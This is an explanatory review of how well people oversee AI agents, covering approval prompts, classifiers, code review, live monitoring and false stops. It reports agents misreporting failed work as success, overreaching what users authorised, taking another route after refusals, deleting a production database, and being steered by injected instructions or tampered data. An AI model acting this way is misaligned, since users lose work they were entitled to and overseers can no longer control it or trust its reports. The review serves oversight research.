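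Interpreting the classifier's 89% also requires a false-stop rate. Anthropic's earlier post reported that the classifier of the time blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. Combining this rate with the 89% gives a d′ of about 3.9, far above any plausible value for the testers, although the two figures come from different versions of the classifier and different commands. The earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with how people typically answer prompts, not with careful review.

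### When judging is the whole task

People catch more failures when their only task is to judge the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through one simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 proposed actions, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond those goals. The overreaching actions were calling the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly about the trip.

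One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a language model had let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to them, including all the overreach. A third group of 35 first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

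| | Every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach approved at prompts | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Overreach that ran, with or without a prompt | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The people who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through, with an adjusted rate 20 percentage points higher than that of the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The difference from the automated group was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The first group completed 94.1% of the required actions and the second 96.9%, and Yan describes completion in the third as high too. Among the participants Yan assigned fully at random, before recruiting extra people for the third group, completion was 3.8 points higher under written rules than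 with approval of every action.

The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a prompt, and then approved the action. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. "Never" rules blocked 31. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" there would have stopped two overreach actions and no useful ones, though participants could not have known that in advance.

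It is less clear why this group approved so much more at the prompts. People who wrote "never" got no prompts for that category, so the prompts went to the more permissive participants, which raises the 67% figure. That can't be the whole explanation, because even if the automatic blocks are counted as refusals, 60% of overreach still ran, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment could not test this. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

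Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes from the participant's point of view. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which is helpful and harmless even if nobody asked for it. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their ranking. Some other approvals are harder to excuse, because the participant had said before the simulated day that they would never want that kind of action. The third group received 56 prompts for such overreach actions and approved 24 of them. Participants may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or gone along with whatever the assistant proposed.

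Both error rates are known for the first group because it decided on every action. It caught 60% of overreach and refused 6% of required actions. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, close to that of the hypothetical overseer used earlier.

### Prompts that state the consequence

An experiment on what the approval prompt shows also gives both error rates. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Misleading text in a vendor's document induces the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The prompt shows the right recipient and an ordinary-looking file name, but the problem is where the file's contents came from, which the prompt doesn't show.

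Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The plainest design gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps in order of time. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one sentence, in this example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the volunteer to decide whether that was allowed. The last two columns before the time follow from the counts that Hossain and colleagues give:

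| Prompt design | Catch rate | False-stop rate | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Restriction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Stated consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 s |

Volunteers in the lower rows of the table were better at telling good requests from bad, and also more willing to refuse. If volunteers with the short description had been as willing to refuse as those in the bottom row, with d′ still at 1.3, they would have caught about 57% of bad requests. So roughly 12 of the 31 percentage points gained came from refusing more, and the rest from judging better.

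Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference in unsafe approvals between the last two designs was 7.9 points in favour of stating the consequence, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With each design, volunteers approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

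Better prompts also take longer to read. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 33 seconds each, a hundred of the fuller prompts would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. Volunteers also rated the fuller designs as much more demanding. Outside an experiment, people would probably respond by reading less.

Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers caught over three times the share of bad requests that Anthropic's testers did. The volunteers may not have been better judges, since an overseer with the same d′ of 1.3 who refused slightly under 1% of acceptable requests would catch 13.6% of the bad ones. Anthropic's testers had good reason to refuse so few requests, because nearly everything they saw was harmless, whereas half of the volunteers' requests were bad. The testers also had coding to finish, while the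 volunteers only had to judge requests. These differences could account for the whole gap, although the kinds of action and the people also differed. The testers' lower catch rate is probably the better guide to everyday use of an agent, where harm is rare and the user is busy.

### Agents that mislead the overseer

The overseer's job is harder still when the agent itself gives misleading information. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks to complete with an agent, such as choosing the best job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In every task, something had compromised the agent, such as hidden instructions or tampered data that led it to favour one candidate or overstate the price of a competing travel option. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and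 counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Participants who saw a general warning at the start, the kind many products display once, later reported something unusual 8.6% of the time. Only 2.7% could correctly describe what had gone wrong. A small reminder beside every answer from the agent raised the reporting rate to 20%. An alert that participants had to acknowledge, and that halted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, raised the rate to 25%.

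These percentages come from questions participants answered after the fact. They aren't catch rates, because participants didn't approve or refuse any action, and someone might refuse a bad result without remembering it as odd. Every task contained an attack, so the study has no false-alarm rate from which to compute d′. The group sizes are also unclear, because the description of the method gives about 100 people per warning but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60.

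The alerts helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, where participants could look up a cited source, the rate of noticing failures rose from 10% to 50%, and in a cover letter task it rose from 6% to 40%. In travel planning and email, which required more detailed checks, it rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. The individual percentages are rough because, going by the results tables, about 20 people did each task with the alert. The pattern still makes sense, since people prompted to check may not know what to look for.

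Technical professionals did no better than other participants. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the result but trust the process. With the general warning, experts noticed the problem 6.8% of the time and others 9.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Higher stakes didn't help much either. Participants noticed the problem 7.3% of the time in the medical report task, which they rated the most serious of the nine. Many who missed an attack trusted agents more afterward, some because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

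### Why prompts are hard to judge

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had switched approvals off or let everything through automatically. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports involved both. These counts can't provide an error rate, because people are more likely to publish a disaster than a near miss, but they help show how the misses happen.

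The basic problem is that a prompt shows a command, while the user needs to know its effects. The `npm test` example in the first section has this problem, and the reports contain other examples. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked it to replace one word in a file and was then asked to approve a small shell script that checked for the file, edited it in place and searched it again. Most people would have to work out what each part does. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future.

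Short commands can be just as hard to judge, since one that installs or builds a program may run code from a package that neither the user nor the agent has read. The agent can't always help, because it often doesn't detect what its own command did. In 68% of incidents where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened. Of the reports that indicate whether the user could recover, 40% describe permanent loss of at least some data.

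In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide whether to approve an agent's action. They interviewed 18 in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Most respondents seem to judge by quick cues. They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and at anything unexpected (64%). Almost all (98%) are more comfortable approving read-only actions. Some check only the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%).

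These cues are reasonable, but they fail in predictable ways. Reading a file can expose secrets, even though it seems safe because it changes nothing. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues catalogued, and nobody can take back a password once someone else has read it. Most practitioners (62%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but to act on that, they have to recognise from the prompt that a file contains something sensitive.

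An action can also be permissible in itself and still go beyond the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace in order to change one project, and it changed others too. The prompt was about access to the workspace, but the interviewee needed to know what the agent would do there. The effect of a refusal can also be unclear. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and took another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A refusal that counts as a catch in an experiment might therefore only delay the harm in practice, if the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

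Zhong and colleagues propose showing people the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. Their experimental file system holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. When the agent tries to open a sensitive file, the system names the file and asks the user whether to allow access. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the system held back the changes in the other 3 for the user to review. The researchers didn't test whether people would notice the damage when reviewing.

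### Approving by habit

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. People probably overstate how carefully they read in such surveys. In screening questions for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users (19%) said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they click "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Neither sample represents users in general, but both shares are higher than the 13.6% who refused the dangerous command.

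A third of the practitioners also said they had become less careful over time. One recalled worrying about permissions until the requests began to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Deadlines also make people less careful. These accounts fit the decline that Anthropic measured within a session, but they describe changes over weeks or months and can't confirm its cause.

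Many users eventually set up the agent to skip some or all approval prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules that cover a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with approvals switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

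A catch rate measured at prompts covers only the commands a person sees. An overseer who catches 60% of the harmful commands they see, but sees only half of them, will stop 30%. The 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment applies only when the dangerous command reaches a person, which it often wouldn't for a user with a broad approval rule. Repeated approvals are also a poor basis for new rules because software that learns from them may treat fatigue as consent, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

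Companies have responded by sending fewer actions to people. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, uses a similar classifier and reports that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Fewer prompts should tire people less, and a larger share of those prompts should be real problems, which gives overseers more reason to read them. But Yan's second group still approved 46% of overreach when it made up seven of their ten prompts.

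## Missed failures when watching or reviewing an agent's work

With an approval prompt, the overseer knows when to decide and what to decide about. Someone who watches an agent live or reviews its work afterwards has to work out which of many steps deserve attention, and can miss a failure by looking at something else. A 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: the overseer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and step in on time. A prompt settles when to step in, at least for the actions that trigger one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper on agents that use computers, treats locating the error as a part of oversight worth studying separately.

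*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases, using a broad definition of an agent that includes chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In one case, an agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a reversed access check that let in strangers and shut out legitimate users. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

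Like the public reports of damaged files, these counts can't provide a miss rate, because a failure that nobody notices won't appear in a database. Measuring how often overseers miss failures requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the failures are.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Before submitting the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

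Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. They spotted another four but failed to fix them, which brings the catch rate to 45%. They readily noticed the visible failures, but a catch rate for these would mean little because nobody could hand in a task until its checks passed. The study doesn't report how often participants wrongly rejected correct code, so d′ can't be calculated.

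The result depended heavily on the defect. One function added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Another was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes because the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants fixed that defect. With so much variation, the 39% is a weak guide to silent defects in general. The researchers designed the six defects, but even if they had been a random sample of all those that agents produce, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 15% to 63%.

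Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap". Practice could also explain some of the improvement. Outside an experiment, overseers are seldom told promptly which failures they missed, so the 28% may be closer to everyday work. But some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

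### How the checks failed

Most of the participants who missed a defect had checked the code in some way. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Generic checks only | 23 |
| Checked for a different problem | 5 |
| Found revealing evidence but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
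| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In the billing task, generic checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code would not necessarily expose the missing refunds. A more specific test, with a cancelled charge, wouldn't expose them either. To find the mistake, a participant had to spot it in the code or try something like a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

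Participants obtained evidence that revealed a defect in 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 of these (86%) and fixed it in 26. In the other five, they misread the evidence: they ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise that the output was wrong. Far more defects got through because participants never produced any evidence of them.

Signal detection theory is limited in what it can explain here, because a participant who runs only the supplied example sees the same correct output whether or not the code has a silent defect. If participants became readier to reject code, they would reject more good functions as well as more bad ones. A warning to be careful can still help if it leads them to choose a better test, as seems to have happened in the second round. Participants ran extra checks about as often as before, but the share of cases with a check relevant to the task's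 requirements rose from 50% to 63%. The share in which they recognised the defect through such checks rose from 31% to 54%, and only this second increase was statistically significant.

Choosing a good test takes skill. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents, technical professionals had no such advantage. Programming skill helps people test a function but may not help them notice that an agent has quietly favoured one job candidate.

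### Confident reviewers

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. They left a silent defect unfixed in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't. A company that rechecked only the work its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore miss most of these failures.

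People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than people who gave low ones.

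Time spent on a task looked like a better sign of whether participants would catch a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. However, part of the difference is probably the time it took to fix the defect after finding it. Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but none of these measurements reliably indicated whether they would catch a defect.

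A visible failure may have made people more careful briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second group had only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. The researchers call the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

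### Agents that report success when they have failed

Silent failures matter more if the agent also tells the overseer that the work is finished. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 recorded runs in which agents built on eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. Advani counts a failed run as a "false success" if the agent claims to have completed something it did not do. In one example, an airline agent says that a $686 refund has gone to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it.

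In the airline and retail settings, Advani puts false successes at 44% to 52% of all failures, and the paper's breakdown by setting gives 45% and 47%. An overseer who accepted every run that the agent reported as complete would miss all of these false successes. Even if that overseer caught every other failure, they would catch only about 54% of failures overall. These agents failed in about 22% of runs. If they claimed success in every run that did succeed, roughly 12% of their success claims were false. Because most of the claims would be accurate, the overseer would have reason to trust the next one.

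Advani sorted the runs automatically by the wording of the agent's last message. The labels matched human judgment on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs, so they seem good enough for estimates of this kind. The rate of false successes also differs greatly between models and settings. In a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things, only 3% of failures were false successes. Advani suggests that the customer's ability to check discourages false reports. That is plausible, but the telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

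The share was 76% in a second set of runs, where coding agents used personal apps for email, payments and shopping. This figure covers only failures in which the agent explicitly declared a result, and it comes from older models such as GPT-4o, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate among current agents.

Advani tested automated judges, not human overseers. Between a customer-service run that succeeded and one that only appeared to, the best judge ranked the false success as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. People who rely on the agent's summary could easily make the same mistake.

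To catch an agent's false report of success, an overseer has to look at the database, the file or the customer's account. Users seem to learn this from experience. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 descriptions of what people would do after an agent failed them. When the agent had misreported its work, people proposed checking the output by hand. But they can respond this way only after discovering that a report was false.

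### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Live monitoring lets the overseer watch what the agent does instead of relying on its report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether this protects people from "dark patterns", website designs that steer users into choices against their interests. A common example is a pre-ticked box for agreeing to share personal data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, for tasks such as buying a product or posting a comment.

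Twenty-two participants did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on the other eight. They didn't know the study was about manipulation. They supervised by watching a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan beside it. They could pause the recording, let it play on to signal approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

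Supervision did reduce harm on average. Participants avoided the manipulation in about 72% of the tasks they did themselves and 84% of those they supervised an agent doing. They did better as supervisors on 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally well on 4 and worse on 2. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, apparently because it counts the ties as improvements.

Much of this improvement probably came from the agent. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose the most careful of the six agents they had tested. Working without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and had stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Separating the two groups gives a different picture of what the supervisors added (the counts follow from the published percentages):

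| | Doing the task | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 patterns that Operator avoided unaided | 109 of 121 (90%) | 119 of 121 (98%) |
| 5 patterns where Operator stopped to ask | 18 of 55 (33%) | 29 of 55 (53%) |

With the 11 patterns in the top row, a supervisor could succeed by letting the agent carry on, so the bottom row is a better test of the supervisors. They did better on those patterns than people working alone, but still fell for the manipulation nearly half the time. Results for single patterns are too uncertain to interpret. The largest improvement was on harmful default settings, which 4 of 12 people working alone avoided, compared with 8 of 10 supervisors. On websites that misleadingly appeared to require an account, 4 of 10 people working alone avoided the manipulation, compared with 3 of 12 supervisors, a difference that could easily be chance.

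The supervisors also avoided some manipulations without recognising them. Many ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as a success because every website contained a dark pattern. On a website without one, stopping for the same reason would have been a false stop, so the experiment can't show whether supervisors were better at telling good actions from bad or just more willing to stop the agent.

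Participants mostly overlooked things the agent did not touch. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and noticed that the bags might be too small. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

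Following the agent also took up attention. Eight participants said they often missed actions because they were switching between the plan and the browser, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. But participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. Otherwise, they tended to accept what the agent did. They were watching a recording, so they could stop the agent but couldn't take over and correct it, which probably made them more likely to watch passively.

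### Fewer failures or better catches

Better oversight can reduce harm if the agent makes fewer mistakes or the overseer corrects more of those it does make. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, which tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved.

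Strategy more reliably affected how often participants were exposed to problematic actions than how often they corrected the ones they could see. Fewer problematic actions occurred with plan-based strategies, but participants' success at correcting visible ones did not improve as much.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters:

share of runs with an uncorrected problem = exposure rate × (1 − correction rate)

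Suppose an agent takes a problematic action in 40% of runs and the user corrects half of these. Then 20% of runs end with an uncorrected problem. If agreeing on a plan reduces the share of runs with a problematic action to 20%, and the user still corrects half, only 10% end with an uncorrected problem. Without a plan, the user would have to correct 75% of the problematic actions to get the same result. Measuring only the correction rate would miss this improvement, because the rate is 50% with or without the plan.

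This supports the effort that developers already put into setting limits and agreeing on plans before an agent starts. But a plan can sound reasonable and still be wrong, and the overseer still faces the same difficulty when something goes wrong during the run. Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues reported that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgment, so giving them more controls would not have been enough.

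### Taking part step by step

An agent can make such moments visible by stopping at them. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called Pista that works inside Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula it used, the cells involved and an explanation. A single formula may fill hundreds of cells, so checking the formula is much easier than checking the results. The user can ask about the step or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

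Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them. Participants said Pista helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One said the step-by-step explanations revealed a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check. Five credited a feature that listed Pista's assumptions before it began. After the task, participants gave fuller explanations of what Pista had done and why.

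Participants identified slightly more issues per session with Pista than with the ordinary agent (an average of 2.12 versus 1.75), but Sabouri and colleagues don't report this difference as statistically significant. The counts also include issues that the software pointed out. Participants met 53% of the task requirements with Pista and 50% without it, so many problems remained with both. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part exposed errors that later review would have missed, but their evidence is mainly what participants said. A proper test would plant the same errors in both versions and compare how many of them participants found. The study had 16 participants, mostly graduate students, so it is better evidence of how working step by step can help than of how much it helps.

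Participants trusted Pista more because they could inspect each step, but this trust may also have a drawback. One participant said that because of it they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". If many users reacted this way, they could catch the same share of failures while being more confident in their checking.

Still, pausing can help when even a perfectly attentive observer would fail. In 60 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent was working with high autonomy. One coding agent, running in Cursor on what should have been a routine task, deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, so someone watching live could have done little to stop it. A pause before the deletion would have given that person time to refuse, but people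 also let many dangerous commands through when they answer approval prompts.

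## False stops

A missed failure often leaves evidence that turns up later, such as an empty database or a refund that never arrived, but a false stop leaves none. Once the agent has halted, nobody sees what it would have done, so a needless interruption looks like one that prevented a disaster. This is one reason researchers measure false stops less often than misses. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command produced a miss rate but no false-stop rate, as did the study of silent defects in Python code. Studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues reported both, with false-stop rates of 6% to 14%. They could do so because the researchers had decided in advance which requests were acceptable, an answer key that nobody has outside an experiment.

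### Replaying a safety driver's interventions

Developers of driverless cars can partly check whether an interruption was necessary. When they test on public roads, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and can take over at any moment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimates what would have happened if the operator had done nothing.

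Waymo gives its driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the operator took over, and simulates how the car would have continued. It then compares the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. An overlap suggests a collision, but the other road users were reacting to what the operator did and might have reacted differently to the software. Waymo therefore simulates their reactions too, using models of how quickly people brake or swerve, and checks again for a collision.

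Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the simulation, the operator doesn't take over and the car keeps slowing. The vehicle behind had no reason to brake in reality, so unless the simulation models how its driver would react, it would run into the slowing car. The operator's needless intervention would then look as though it had prevented a crash.

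In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with an operator on board. Simulations of what would have happened without the operators' interventions predicted 29 contacts with another vehicle or person. The interventions prevented 27 of these. In the other two cases, the car collided even after the operator took over, but the simulated collision was somewhat worse. None of the 29 simulated contacts would have been likely to cause severe injury, though five would probably have set off an airbag.

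More than 99.9% of interventions led to no contact in simulation. Schwall and colleagues don't give the total, but these figures imply at least 27,000 interventions, or about one every 225 miles.

The count includes every time the car left automated mode, and only a "tiny fraction" of those had to do with safety, so it would be wrong to call 99.9% of them false stops. The share of justified stops depends on the size of that fraction, which Waymo didn't publish. If operators took over for safety reasons 270 times, about one in ten of those interventions prevented a contact, but the share rises to half if they did so only 54 times. Counting only prevented contacts is also a narrow test, because an operator who prevents a near miss has arguably done the right thing too.

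The simulation covers only a few seconds and gives each simulated driver a single reaction, whereas a real driver might have been looking at a phone. It may therefore show collisions that would not have happened, or miss some that would have. Waymo was also using its own models to judge its own cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) treats this kind of replay as one method among several and describes closed-course tests to check the simulator's assumptions.

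The figures come from 2019 software and an unusual kind of overseer. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, banned phones and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only job was to watch the car, while people who supervise coding agents rarely do only that.

### Replaying a software agent

Replay is harder for software agents because a session may continue for many turns after an interruption, and what the user says next depends on what the agent does. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects an agent for committing a code change too early. If the agent doesn't commit early during replay, the recorded correction makes no sense.

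Kim and colleagues' system infers from a recording what the user wanted, what they would accept and what led them to make each request. A language model then writes new replies to fit what the agent does. On a scale from 0 to 100, these replies scored 53 for similarity to what the real user had written. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested. Kim and colleagues use the system to compare coding agents, where such errors may partly cancel out, but it would be an unreliable way to decide whether a particular interruption was needless. The simulated user in *SWE-Together* (2026), a related benchmark, can't interrupt an agent during its turn.

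*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools, comes closer to Waymo's method. It can restart a recorded run from a saved point and try an alternative, such as blocking an action or asking for approval. The possible verdicts include safe completion and over-refusal. This is meant to show which intervention prevents harm while preserving as much of the task as possible. Researchers could apply this method at the points where real overseers stepped in.

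### How often people interrupt agents

Usage data show how often people interrupt an agent, but not how often they are right to. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn is everything Claude Code does between receiving a message and stopping.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate was stable over time. In about 46% of turns, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Interruptions may be less common partly because the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, which left little time to step in.

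Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The most common were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

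A stop made for any of these reasons could be right or false. Someone who already has enough help may stop an agent that was doing fine, which is technically a false stop but does almost no harm. An agent that seemed stuck might have been about to finish. An agent that lacked some context might have found it without help, asked for it, or built the wrong thing. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users may sometimes interrupt to tell it something it should have asked about.

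A session's outcome can't show whether an interruption was justified, because the interruption itself can affect the outcome. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of every session, then read the 50 lowest-rated ones themselves. One of the most common problems was that the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent produced anything useful, which contributed to the low rating.

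### Why experienced users interrupt more

The rise from 5% to 9% could mean that experienced users are better at noticing trouble. It could also mean that more of their turns need a stop, or that they stop more turns needlessly. An interruption rate combines all of these:

interruption rate = bH + (1 − b)F

As before, b is the base rate, H the catch rate and F the false-stop rate, here counted per turn. With invented numbers for 1,000 turns, each explanation produces about the same increase:

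| | Turns that need a stop | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Interruptions | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 100 | 40% | 1.1% | 50 | 80% |
| Notices more trouble | 100 | 80% | 1.1% | 90 | 89% |
| Has more trouble to notice | 200 | 40% | 1.1% | 89 | 90% |
| Stops more turns needlessly | 100 | 40% | 5.6% | 90 | 44% |

Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users supervise differently. New users tend to approve actions one by one, so they can refuse a bad command at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, about twice as often as new users, so they have to stop the agent mid-run instead. If so, some of the rise in interruptions is a shift from refusing to interrupting, and the total number of stops might even have fallen. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may be better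 at judging when to step in, and acknowledges that they may be attempting harder tasks.

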